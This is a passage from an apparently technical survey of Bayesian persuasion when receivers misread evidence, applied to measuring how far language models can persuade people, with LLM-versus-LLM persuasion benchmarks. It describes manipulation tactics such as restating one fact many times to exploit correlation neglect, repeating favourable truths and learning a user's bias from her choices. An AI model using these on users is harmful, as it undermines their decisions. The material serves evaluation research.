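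The two kinds of underreaction happen to give the same rate at 0.5 but very different rates at 0.25. Under Grether's rule, a judge accepts proof no matter how weakly she reacts to ordinary evidence, so the rate never falls below 0.3. An evaluator therefore needs to know how people respond to very strong evidence, not just that they underreact.

Under these rules, even a message with no information about the case can change a judge's belief. It leaves a Bayesian at 0.3 but moves the judge who neglects the base rate to 0.40. Another judge might end up at a weighted average of the correct posterior and a fixed suspicion of 0.8. If the suspicion gets 40% of the weight, she convicts everybody after an uninformative investigation. De Clippel and Zhang therefore measure the sender's gain against sending no message rather than an empty one. A trial of a chatbot could likewise find different uplifts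 depending on whether the control group reads an irrelevant text or nothing.

A sender can also raise the average belief of a judge who neglects the base rate. Her average belief can reach at most 0.40, about 0.10 above the prior, and the empty message is enough to reach it. A sender can't change the average belief of a Bayesian or of a conservative judge, who moves a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior and so keeps the same average.

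With three or more states, overreaction also affects which messages work. Suppose a phone is equally likely to have a good camera, have a good battery or be faulty, and a customer buys if she thinks the probability of a fault is at most 0.25. The seller praises the camera of every phone with a good camera and the battery of every phone with a good battery. For a faulty phone, he picks one of the two at random. After either message, a Bayesian still puts the probability of a fault at 1/3. A customer with q = 2 squares the likelihoods of 1, 0 and 1/2, so she puts it at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and always buys. If the seller says only "buy it" about every phone, this customer also stays at 1/3 and never buys.

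A sender facing a Bayesian can always replace the messages that lead to one action with a plain recommendation of that action, without changing what the receiver does. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, with more than two states, this principle fails under Grether's rule whenever q differs from 1. A chatbot that gives a specific reason for each product may therefore sell more than one that only recommends products, even if its reasons reveal nothing about which products are faulty.

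Whether a sender does better with a rational receiver or one who makes mistakes depends on the problem. For any two different updating rules with one-to-one distortion functions, the sender does better with the first rule in some problem and with the second in another. In one example, an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager, who may launch a venture under Abe, launch it under his colleague Bob, or drop it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 from running a good venture and loses 2 from running a bad one, but the manager gives the job to Bob if her belief that the venture is good goes above 0.8. With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to keep his evidence vague enough to leave her belief at 0.8, and he earns 0.25 on average. If the manager moves only 90% of the way from her prior to the Bayesian belief, Abe can reveal more before she turns to Bob, and he earns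 0.30. The conservative manager is better for Abe only because his payoff depends on whether the venture is good. When a sender cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does, more conservatism can never increase the most he can gain.

### Which mistakes the method covers

An updating rule has a distortion function if the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the ratio of that message's probabilities across the states. Suppose one investigation returns "guilty" for all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones, and another returns it for 70% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. The ratio is 7 to 3 in both, so a judge whose rule has a distortion function must hold the same belief after either message. The message's wording, its overall frequency and the other messages she might have seen can't affect her belief.

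Conservatism and Grether's rule pass this test, as does a receiver who updates correctly but treats small probabilities as larger than they are when she chooses. A person who stops paying attention when an investigation has too many possible results fails it, because her belief depends on messages she could have received but didn't. A person who sometimes mistakes unwelcome evidence for welcome evidence also fails, because the same message can lead her to different beliefs on different occasions.

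The failure that matters most for chatbots is *correlation neglect*, treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose the judge receives K copies of one laboratory report and counts each as a separate finding. She raises the likelihood ratio to the power K, so she behaves like a judge with q = K. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is 0.60 with one copy, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. The drawing works for any fixed number of copies, but the prosecutor chooses the number, so no single distortion function describes the judge. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a sender with enough correlated messages can come close to his ideal outcome. A language model can easily restate one fact in ten ways. If readers count each restatement as new evidence, the ceiling is close to 1 and the theory puts almost no limit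 on persuasion.

### Small errors near the threshold

The prosecutor's best investigation for a Bayesian judge leaves her belief in guilt at exactly 0.5 when she convicts. If a judge with a = 0.99 sees the same investigation, her belief reaches only 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.498, and she acquits everybody. The prosecutor could have convicted 59.8% of defendants by designing the investigation for this judge. An evaluator who tested a model on her might give it a sender score of zero and wrongly conclude that it cannot persuade, even though it had solved the textbook problem perfectly.

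In de Clippel and Zhang's version, a cautious prosecutor fears that the judge's belief may be off by some small amount, so he aims above the threshold by that amount. If he aims for 0.55, his conviction rate is 0.3/0.55, or about 0.545, and the investigation works on every judge whose a is at least 0.8. He gives up five or six convictions per 100 cases. Real persuaders have good reason to leave such a margin, so a model that scores a little below 1 may be showing good judgement.

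The sudden drop to zero also depends on the assumption that the judge always takes the better action, however small its advantage. *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) adds random noise to her choice, so that the probability of an action rises smoothly with its expected payoff. Concavification still gives the ceiling. Suppose she convicts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(μ − 0.5))), where μ is her belief that the defendant is guilty. This probability is 50% at a belief of 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Falling short of 0.5 by 0.002 now lowers the conviction rate after a "guilty" message by only one percentage point. But the textbook investigation leads to the conviction of only 30% of defendants overall, since she now acquits half of those she believes are guilty with probability 0.5. The prosecutor does best to aim for a belief of about 0.62, which raises the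 overall conviction rate to 44%. Noise in her choices therefore removes the sudden drop, lowers the ceiling, and gives a sender a reason to be more convincing than the threshold requires.

### Different priors, and framing

After one message, a judge with p = 0.5 and q = 1 is indistinguishable from a Bayesian whose prior is 0.40. A mistaken or merely different prior is another case of a distortion function. The receiver's odds are the correct odds multiplied by a constant, which is her prior odds divided by the correct prior odds. Alonso and Câmara derived this link and showed that it is the same for every experiment. So disagreement gives the sender no new distributions of beliefs to choose from, but it changes his ceiling because, as with the politician's pilot study, he and the receiver expect the same messages with different frequencies.

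Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge's prior is 0.2. She convicts only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 4, so the prosecutor can get all the guilty defendants and a quarter of the innocent ones convicted, which is 47.5% of all defendants. If only 20% were guilty, as she believes, he could get at most 40% convicted.

A sender who can also choose the receiver's prior can gain even more. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models *framing* as this kind of choice. A framing is a message that is the same in every state, such as an advertising slogan, and the shift it causes in the receiver's prior need not follow Bayes' rule. When a signal arrives, she updates correctly from the new prior. In the paper's main example, a clothing brand writes one slogan for a whole product line, which is the framing, and then chooses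 which products to discount, which is the signal.

If framing could raise the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.35 while 30% of defendants were still guilty, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor could achieve would rise from 0.60 to 0.68. If it could raise her prior to 0.5, the prosecutor would not need any evidence. The maximum with framing therefore depends on how far framing can shift people's priors, which is an empirical question.

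The effect of a small change in framing depends on whether the sender can adjust the signal to match. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, and a fixed investigation recommends convicting all the guilty and half the innocent. (The published example swaps guilty and innocent.) If the judge's prior is 0.33, a recommendation to convict leaves her belief in guilt just below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everybody. If framing nudges her prior to 1/3, she convicts about two thirds of all defendants. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps almost always exist when the signal is fixed and at least one of its messages can appear in every state. If the sender instead chooses the best signal for each framing, his payoff changes continuously with the prior. In this example, the same nudge would then raise the conviction rate only from 66% to 66.5%.

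When someone tests a model on a fixed set of facts, two wordings of those facts may produce very different results because some readers are near a threshold, even though neither wording shifts beliefs much.

Dütting and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict the effect of a framing. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 the slogan and product description of the outdoor brand Patagonia and asked what style-conscious shoppers would believe about the clothes. There were four possibilities, since the clothes could be chic or functional and either durable or not. They also asked 55 people to judge, from the same shoppers' point of view, which of two descriptions was more likely, and converted the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's were further away but ranked the four possibilities in the same order. The sender's best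 payoff was similar with each set of estimates.

They then had each model rewrite the text over several rounds, using GPT-5.2's estimates of the shoppers' beliefs to score every draft. Both models improved on Patagonia's wording for this audience, and Claude's best draft scored higher than GPT-5.2's. Neither reached the score a sender could get if words could produce any prior. No shopper read the new drafts, so the gains were measured only on a simulated reader. The human comparison covers one piece of text, and its participants guessed what other people would think. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the calculation can be done with natural language than that the resulting slogans persuade people.

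### Why a conversation can beat a single message

So far the sender has sent one message, but people usually talk with a chatbot over several turns. The number of turns doesn't change the most a sender can gain from a Bayesian receiver, because a single message can always produce the same distribution of beliefs as the whole conversation. If the receiver isn't Bayesian, the sender may be able to gain more over several turns than the one-message maximum.

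For the judge who moves halfway, the best single investigation clears 57 of 100 defendants, all of them innocent. A Bayesian would then be certain of their innocence, and no further evidence could change her mind. This judge's belief in their guilt has fallen only from 0.3 to 0.15, so the prosecutor can order a second test. If the test returns "guilty" for every guilty person and for 3.1% of innocent ones, a "guilty" result raises her belief to 0.5. She then convicts about two more people, and the conviction rate rises from 0.43 to 0.45.

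*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that such a gain exists whenever the receiver has two actions, the sender always prefers the one the receiver would not take at her prior, and she is conservative in this way. The paper assumes that her belief after each message becomes her prior for the next. However long the prosecutor continues, the judge's average belief in the guilt of innocent defendants can't rise above 0.3, so she can reach 0.5 for at most 60% of them. The conviction rate therefore can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. In the paper's example, which has a prior of 0.25, a single message achieves 1/3 and no conversation can achieve more than 0.625. The exact maximum is hard to find even in problems this simple, because two conversations with the same correct posterior can leave the judge with different beliefs, and the concavification drawing no longer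 applies.

Conversation can also move the average belief of conservative people, which no single message can do. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people move halfway towards any evidence. The sender first reveals whether the claim is true. If it is false, he stops, and their belief stays at 0.25. If it is true, he reveals this again, raising their belief from 0.75 to 0.875. The average belief therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, even though every message was true. Repeating the good news indefinitely raises the average to 0.625, and Azrieli and Das find a more complicated plan that reaches 0.635. A chatbot that repeats favourable facts and mentions unfavourable ones only once could shift average opinion without saying anything false.

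For some mistakes, the one-message ceiling also holds for conversations. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that, under some technical conditions, one message is as good as two in every problem exactly when the receiver's rule is *divisible*. A rule is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Grether's rule is divisible when p = 1, whatever the value of q, so the ceilings for the judges who underreact or overreact by that rule also hold for conversations.

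Base-rate neglect is not divisible, so the judge's final belief depends on how the evidence is split into messages. With p = 0.5, she takes the square root of her odds each time she receives a message. An empty first message moves her from 0.3 to 0.40. When the real investigation follows, she takes the square root again, and the best conviction rate rises from 0.76 to about 0.87. With enough empty messages, the prosecutor can bring her as close to 0.5 as he likes, and the rate approaches 1. Kobayashi considers such outcomes unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of rounds or using another rule. That seems right, since few people would lose confidence in what they know about crime rates after hearing repeated empty messages. The rule may therefore predict conversations poorly even if it fits one-message experiments well.

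The assumption that people start each update from their last belief also needs checking. If the receiver instead combines all the evidence correctly and distorts only her final belief, a conversation gains the sender no more than the best single message would. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment in which many participants did not simply start from their last belief. It would therefore help evaluators of a chatbot to record beliefs during the conversation as well as at the end.

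### When the sender has to learn the bias

The ceilings also assume that the sender knows how the receiver misreads evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who does not know the fraction a but deals with the same receiver many times and sees what she does. One example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud, where some merchants take a warning seriously and others largely discount it.

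The sender loses more by overestimating a than by underestimating it. Suppose the judge's true a is 0.7, for which the best conviction rate is 51%. A prosecutor who designs for 0.6 gives her stronger evidence than she needs and still convicts 47% of defendants. A prosecutor who designs for 0.8 raises her belief in guilt to only 0.475, below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she convicts nobody. The sender should therefore approach the true value from below. In the method that Pan and colleagues propose, the sender starts with the lowest a at which persuasion is possible and raises the guess in equal steps until the receiver refuses. The sender then searches the gap between the last two guesses in much smaller steps, and repeats the process.

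They measure performance by regret, the total payoff a sender loses by not knowing the value of a from the start. Over T rounds, their method's regret grows no faster than log log T, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. The more obvious method of repeatedly halving the range of possible values guarantees only log T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log log T is about 2.6, though each bound also includes a constant that depends on the problem.

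The results are mathematical, apart from a small simulation, and they assume a receiver whose bias never changes and who makes no random errors. They still suggest that a system with a long record of one user's choices could quickly get close to the most it could gain by persuading her, even if it never observed her beliefs. With two states and two actions, the system would only need to learn how strong the evidence must be before she acts, without working out whether she is stubborn or has an unusual prior.

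### Whose ceiling it is

The maximum conviction rate of 0.43, for the judge who moves only halfway from her prior to the Bayesian posterior, depends on her prior, her threshold and how she updates, and on what the sender wants and knows. It does not measure how well any model writes. The maximum also depends on whether the sender can send one message or many, and whether he can choose the framing.

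If an evaluator used the Bayesian ceiling for everybody, a model's score would depend partly on how the receiver reads evidence. A perfect single-message persuader would score 0.71 with the judge who moves halfway and 1.26 with the judge who neglects the base rate. An evaluator can rank two models by conviction rate alone if they face similar groups of people on the same task. The ceiling matters when the groups differ, or when the evaluator wants to know how much room for persuasion remains.

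The ceiling for a mixed population depends on whether the sender can tell people apart. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who is unsure of the receiver's updating rule should average his payoff function over the possible rules and concavify the result. Suppose half of the judges are Bayesian and half move only halfway to the Bayesian posterior. A prosecutor who must use one investigation for all of them should design it to convince the judges who move halfway, which gives a conviction rate of 0.43. If he can tailor the investigation to each judge, the rate is the average of 0.60 and 0.43, or 0.51. A language model should face the higher ceiling if it personalises its messages and the lower one if it sends everybody the same text.

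The evaluator also has to measure the distortion separately from the persuasion. A conviction rate of 43% could come from a perfect persuader facing a judge whose belief moves half as far as a Bayesian's would, or from a mediocre persuader facing a Bayesian judge. An evaluator who estimates a from the same conversations he uses to score the model can't distinguish these cases, and can always attribute the model's failure to a stubborn audience. One remedy is to show the same people neutral evidence of known strength, estimate their distortion from how they respond, and then calculate the ceiling. This works only if people treat a chatbot's arguments as they treat neutral evidence, which the evaluator would also have to test.

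## Whether more information helps people who misread evidence

Misreading evidence also changes what the receiver gains from a message. A Bayesian can't expect to lose by hearing advice, or by replacing one adviser with a more informative one. For people who misread evidence, the second guarantee fails much more easily than the first.

### Blackwell's ordering

In Blackwell's ordering, one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Equivalently, splitting some of the less informative signal's posteriors into more extreme ones, while keeping the average of each split unchanged, produces the more informative signal. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) presents this as the information half of Blackwell's theorem. The value half is that a Bayesian never loses from a more informative signal.

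*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) has an example that can be read as a choice between two chatbots. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. A person can accept a gamble that gains her 20 if the claim is true and loses her 30 if it is false, or decline and get nothing. If she gives the claim a probability of μ, accepting has an expected value of 50μ − 30, so she should accept when μ is above 0.6.

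The plain chatbot says "no" a third of the time, which proves the claim false. Otherwise it says "yes", which should raise her belief to 3/4. The graded chatbot splits those "yes" answers equally into "probably" and "almost certainly", which should raise her belief to 5/8 and 7/8 respectively. These average 3/4, so the graded chatbot is more informative.

A Bayesian accepts after every positive answer. On average, she earns 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 with the plain chatbot and 1/3 × 1.25 + 1/3 × 13.75 = 5 with the graded one. The extra detail can't hurt her, because she could treat the two positive answers as the same. It would help a Bayesian who needed a belief of 0.8 before accepting, since only the graded chatbot ever convinces her.

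Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. The plain chatbot passes every true claim and a third of the false ones. A strict chatbot might pass two thirds of the true claims and no false ones. Both are right five times in six, but a Bayesian facing this gamble earns 5 with the plain chatbot and 6.67 with the strict one. If she instead stood to win 30 or lose 20, she would earn 11.67 with the plain chatbot and 10 with the strict one. An accuracy score therefore doesn't establish that one model is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense.

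### A richer signal can lead to worse decisions

Suppose instead that the person moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. The plain chatbot's "yes" raises her belief to 5/8, which is enough for her to accept, so her expected payoff is 5, the same as the Bayesian's. The graded chatbot's "probably" raises her belief only to 9/16, so she declines, although accepting would gain her 1.25 on average. She still accepts after "almost certainly", which raises her belief to 11/16. Her expected payoff with the graded chatbot is therefore 13.75/3, or about 4.58, which is less than with the plain chatbot even though the graded one gives her more information.

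Whitmeyer's main theorem shows that, among updating rules that have a distortion function, only Bayes' rule meets two requirements. More information must never lower a person's expected payoff in any decision, and a signal that is strictly more informative than another must be strictly better in at least one decision.

Extra detail is guaranteed not to hurt a person only if her expected payoff is a convex function of the correct posterior, as U is for a Bayesian. A convex function has no jumps, except possibly at its ends. The person who moves halfway accepts only when the correct posterior reaches 0.7, so her payoff jumps from zero to 5 there and is not convex. When 3/4 is split into 5/8 and 7/8, she no longer accepts at 5/8, which is below 0.7, and her payoff there is zero.

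Almost any other mistake allows a similar construction. If her belief is y when the correct one is x, we can choose a gamble that breaks even at y. Small changes in the evidence then change whether she takes it, even though the gamble is clearly good or clearly bad at x. The construction fails only if her belief doesn't respond to small changes in the evidence.

The theorem needs its second requirement because somebody who ignores all evidence never loses from having more of it, though she never gains either. With two states, more information also never hurts a person who follows Bayes' rule but keeps her belief between 0.1 and 0.9. Some of it is useless to her, such as evidence that splits a posterior of 0.95 into 0.92 and 0.98, because her belief stays at 0.9. With three or more states, no such compromise between ignoring all evidence and fully following Bayes' rule works.

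Some rules without a distortion function meet both requirements. Whitmeyer constructs one that limits how extreme a belief can become and loosens the limit as the whole signal becomes more informative. Yang and Yang show that a version of Blackwell's equivalence holds under divisible rules, but the half about the value of information has to leave out some ordinary decisions, so these rules don't offer another way to meet both requirements.

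The theorem shows that the person loses in some decision with some pair of signals, but not how often or how much. In the example she loses 0.42 out of 5. Whitmeyer also considers a single fixed decision, where more information always helps a person who acts like a Bayesian unaware of some of her options. This condition is still demanding. If there are only two options, she must switch between them at exactly the right point or never switch.

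### Overreaction can make advice worse than none

Suppose she faces the same gamble with a weak chatbot. Its "no" still proves the claim false, but it says "yes" eight times in nine, and a "yes" should raise her belief only to 9/16. A Bayesian would decline. In Whitmeyer's other example, the person overreacts and ends at 5/8, so she accepts a gamble whose true value is 50 × 9/16 − 30 = −1.875. Her expected loss is 8/9 × 1.875, or about 1.67, whereas without advice she would have declined and lost nothing. A person who follows Grether's rule with q = 2 ends at 0.62 and makes almost the same mistake.

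Raising the stakes raises the loss in proportion. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine a malevolent party who knows how a person updates but not which message she has seen, and who chooses which gambles to offer her. He can make her expected loss as large as he likes if any of her beliefs lies outside the range of the correct posteriors, as 5/8 lies outside the range from 0 to 9/16. The judge who neglects the base rate can be exploited even after an empty message, because it moves her from 0.3 to 0.40 and she would then accept a bet that breaks even at 0.35.

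Underreaction is much safer than overreaction. Morris and Shin (1997), in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, studied people who know the prior but misunderstand the signal, and found the exact condition under which the signal still helps them in every decision. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, interprets the condition more clearly and also covers people whose prior is wrong. If a person underreacts, so that each new belief lies between her own prior and the correct posterior, she is never worse off on average than with no information.

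Suppose a message leads a receiver who underreacts to evidence to switch actions. The expected advantage of the new action over the old one is linear in her belief. It was zero or negative at her prior and is positive at her new belief. The correct posterior lies further along in the same direction, so the true advantage is at least as large as she thinks. Every switch therefore improves on her original choice, and she errs only by not going far enough. So a sender can't make the stubborn receivers in the model of Pan and colleagues worse off, even after learning exactly how much they discount his messages.

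However, not everything that psychologists call underreaction qualifies. The phone seller's two messages, praising the camera or the battery, both leave the correct probability of a fault at 1/3. A customer who underreacts by Grether's rule with q = 0.5 puts it at about 0.41, because she gives too much weight to a fault, which only half fits the message. If a phone is worth buying whenever the probability of a fault is below 0.375, she would buy without a message but refuse after either one.

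The guarantee can also fail in a conversation. For the judge who moves halfway, the prosecutor's first investigation leads to 87 right verdicts in 100. After his second, the number falls to 85, because she convicts about two defendants whom the first had proved innocent. Her belief in their guilt was already too high after the first investigation, and the second raised it further.

### What a wrong prior adds

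Information can be worth more to a person with mistaken beliefs than to a Bayesian. Braghieri shows that its value to her equals

(value to a Bayesian) + (loss from her wrong prior if she hears nothing) − (loss from misreading the signal).

In Braghieri's example, a driver wants to enter a German car park that has two gates, marked *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). The entrance is on the right in 80% of car parks, and choosing the correct gate is worth 1. A driver who knows these odds and can read German gains 0.2 from the signs, because they raise her success rate from 0.8 to 1. A British driver who expects the entrance on the left succeeds only 20% of the time without the signs, which is 0.6 less than the driver who knows the odds. If she reads German, the signs also make up this difference, so they are worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 to her. If she confuses the two words, she always chooses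 the wrong gate, and the signs are worth 0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2.

A large receiver-side gain may therefore reflect how wrong people were to begin with more than how informative the model is. Similarly, when people decide worse with AI advice than without it, the advice may still contain information that someone who interpreted it better could have used.

### Correct beliefs or the person's own

So far, the person has acted on her own beliefs, while the calculation has used the correct beliefs to value her choices. Whitmeyer calls this a paternalistic evaluation. The alternative is to value each choice by the belief she held when she made it. By that standard, information is never worse than none, because she switches only when the new action looks better to her. The person who overreacts to the weak chatbot thinks each gamble she accepts is worth 1.25, so its advice appears to gain her 8/9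 × 1.25 = 1.11.

The choice of standard can also reverse the ranking of two models. A Bayesian facing this gamble would gain 10 from learning for certain whether the claim is true, so dividing each gain by 10 gives a receiver score.

| Chatbot and reader | Gain by correct beliefs | Gain by her own beliefs | Receiver score, correct beliefs | Receiver score, own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, moves halfway | 5.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
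| Graded, moves halfway | 4.58 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Weak, overreacts | −1.67 | 1.11 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

The person who moves halfway earns more with the plain chatbot but values the graded one more. Whitmeyer proves that, judged by a person's own beliefs, more information is never worse and sometimes strictly better if and only if her distortion is *affine*, meaning that her belief is a fixed multiple of the correct posterior plus a fixed shift. Moving a constant fraction of the way to the correct posterior is affine, but Grether's rule is affine only where it coincides with Bayes' rule.

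One can also use the overreacting person's own forecast of how often each message will appear. If she expects her beliefs to average to her prior, she must expect "yes" 80% of the time instead of 89%. The weak chatbot's advice then looks worth 1.00 to her.

Correct beliefs are the better standard for judging whether persuasion benefits the person, because the loss of 1.67 is what she would actually incur on average. An evaluator can apply this standard by averaging the real outcomes of many decisions, without working out anyone's correct posterior. Ratings that users give before they know the outcome are probably closer to the other standard, and in these examples they would be higher for the graded chatbot than for the plain one, and positive even for the weak one.

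Some questions have no outcome that settles who was right. Braghieri notes that one can then read the "true" probabilities as those of an outside Bayesian observer. The score will depend on which observer the evaluator picks, so the evaluator should report that choice with the score.

### Ranking two models

Proving that one model is more informative than another also proves that it is better for Bayesian users. For other users, that it is better is only a prediction, which an evaluator should check by comparing the decisions those users make with each model.

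The prediction is most reliable when both models give the same two answers and people trust those answers to a fixed degree. Suppose a person's belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.65 whenever a chatbot says "yes" and to 0.35 whenever it says "no", however accurate the chatbot is. Whatever she has to decide, she does at least as well with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time as with one that is right 70% of the time, because she responds to each answer the same way with both and the more accurate one misleads her less often. Braghieri proves a more general version for two states and two messages, provided the person knows which message points to which state.

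This person underreacts to both chatbots. She would overreact to one that was right only 60% of the time, and listening to it could leave her worse off. The same habit can therefore be harmless with a good model but harmful with a poor one. A measurement of how people respond to one model may not apply to the next.

The ranking is less reliable when the better model also changes the form of its answers, as the graded chatbot did. In *Meaningful Information*, Braghieri (2026) develops measures of information that account for how people interpret a signal, and finds in three empirical applications that they can differ sharply from standard measures.

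An evaluator can also separate the shortfall caused by the model from the shortfall caused by the reader. With the graded chatbot, the person who moves halfway falls 5.42 short of the 10 she could have earned. She loses 5 because the chatbot's answers leave the truth uncertain, and 0.42 because she misreads "probably". The developer could recover the 0.42 by merging the two positive answers into one, but users who need a belief of 0.8 before they accept would then lose everything they gain from the chatbot.

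## Simulations in which language models persuade other models

To calculate a sender score, experimenters need to know the receiver's prior, her payoffs and how she updates her beliefs, which they can rarely observe in people. When a second language model plays the receiver, they can assign the prior and the payoffs, ask for a belief after every message, and run hundreds of conversations cheaply. Making the model update in a known way is harder, and the results depend heavily on how it updates.

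### A benchmark made from debates

Cheng and You built the most direct test of the theory. They took claims from four collections of human arguments: a persuasion study by the AI company Anthropic, the website debate.org, the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and Perspectrum, a set of claims from debating sites. In each of 475 test cases, one model (the sender) argues for a claim, and another (the receiver) rates its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The receiver is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, instructed to act as a Bayesian whose payoff is highest when its opinion is correct. The sender gets either one round or three, and the receiver can ask questions. They measure the gain as the average rise in the receiver's rating.

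DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained the most, with 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04, GPT-4o gained 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.42 against a copy of itself. Cheng and You also trained an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for messages that raised the rating. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved against two receivers not used in training.

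Cheng and You divide DeepSeek-R1's gains of 0.23 and 1.27 points by 7 and describe them as 3.29% and 18.14% of the whole scale. Because the scale starts at 1, a rating can rise by at most 6 points. The gains are 3.8% and 21.2% of that range, but neither pair of percentages is a sender score.

The formula printed for the sender's payoff also contains a mistake. It reads

v(μ) = max over a of E[payoff to the sender from action a],

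so it assumes that the sender picks the receiver's action. In this benchmark the sender's payoff depends only on the rating, and the rating the sender likes best is always 7. The formula therefore gives the same payoff at every belief, and every gain, including the best possible one, would be zero. The correct payoff is the one the sender gets from the action that is best for the receiver at belief μ. Cheng and You state this correctly in their summary of the theory, and the positive gains in their results show that they did not measure them with the printed formula. The mistake also appears in their formula for the training reward. There it only subtracts a constant, which doesn't change which messages earn the most.

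### A gain too large for a Bayesian

DeepSeek-R1's three-round gain of 1.27 points exceeds the one-point limit for a Bayesian receiver with squared loss and a calibrated prior. The limit is the same for one round and three. If the receiver's priors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling would average 0.46 points, and DeepSeek-R1's sender score would be 0.5 after one round and 2.8 after three. A score of 2.8 means that Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the calculation's assumptions about the receiver.

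One possible reason is the loss function, since a receiver that minimises plain distance can move by several points. But in both conversations that Cheng and You print in full, the receiver starts roughly neutral, which is some evidence that it doesn't minimise plain distance.

The instructions suggest a better explanation. They tell the sender to win the receiver over, but they tell the receiver that the sender wants to influence it but "still uses the information objectively". A receiver that believes this will give one-sided evidence too much weight. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 cites a German school curriculum that supposedly reduced bullying stigma by 40%, and nothing in the setup checks whether such figures are real. The instructions therefore mislead the receiver about how the sender chooses its messages, which the Bayesian ceiling assumes the receiver knows.

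The receiver's priors may also be miscalibrated, but this is hard to check because many of the claims are matters of opinion. One such claim is that society attaches an unreasonable stigma to physical violence compared with other kinds of harm.

Cheng and You found that gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim. They regard this as confirming the theory because they argue that persuasion should work best at intermediate priors. Their argument is roughly right for a receiver with a single yes-or-no decision. On a seven-point scale with squared loss, however, the ceiling on the gain rises and falls between 0 and 1 in the same way across nearly the whole range of priors. It averages half a point for both sceptical and sympathetic receivers, and disappears only above a prior of 11/12, where the receiver already answers 7. The pattern is therefore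 weak evidence that the receiver is Bayesian.

### How much depends on the receiver

DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points in one round against Llama-3.1-8B but 1.48 against Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Llama-3.2-3B before training.

| Receiver | Llama-3.2-3B, one round | DeepSeek-R1, one round | Llama-3.2-3B, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
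| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

In one round, replacing the tiny sender with DeepSeek-R1 adds at most 0.27 points, while replacing the Llama receiver with Mistral adds more than 1.2 points for either sender. Much of Mistral's change therefore seems to depend little on the sender's skill. Mistral may agree more after reading any argument. An evaluator could measure this effect by having the sender write about an unrelated subject, and then subtract it.

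Cheng and You call Llama-3.1-8B the least persuadable of the three receivers. This is true for one round, but Qwen2.5-7B moves less over three rounds. A correction for a receiver's persuadability would therefore have to depend on the length of the conversation.

"Measuring the persuasion uplift of language models with the value of information from Bayesian persuasion" gives partly practical reasons for using models as receivers. Studies with people are expensive, and persuasion among people varies so much between subjects and audiences that results are hard to compare. The paper also cites research in which language models approximate Bayesian inference. It acknowledges that models can make incoherent probability judgements and may not consistently pursue the goals they are given, and it recommends that future work allow for differences between receivers.

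They also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewers considered the direction of the receiver's change reasonable in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. They rated the size of the change at about 5 on a scale from 1 ("very unreasonable") to 7 ("very reasonable"). The receiver's behaviour therefore looks plausible to people, but the ratings don't show that it follows Bayes' rule, because the correct change depends on how strong the arguments were, which nobody knew. The ratings also don't show how far the same arguments would have moved the reviewers themselves.

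### Games with a known optimum

A simulation can avoid the problem of the unknown ceiling by starting from a game that theorists have already solved. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with the prosecutor and the judge, the speed-trap problem, and a professor who writes recommendation letters. A third of the professor's students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 from every hire. The professor's best strategy is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all students hired, compared with one third if the letters were honest.

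In the simulation, the professor model reads a description of a student and writes a letter, and the employer model reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. Li and colleagues search for good instructions to give each model, such as what tone to take or how much detail to include, rather than retraining the models. Each side starts with one set of instructions. The program plays every pair of instructions against each other, works out how often each side should use each set, and asks a language model to propose new instructions that would do better against the other side's current mixture. It adds these to the pool and repeats until it finds no improvement.

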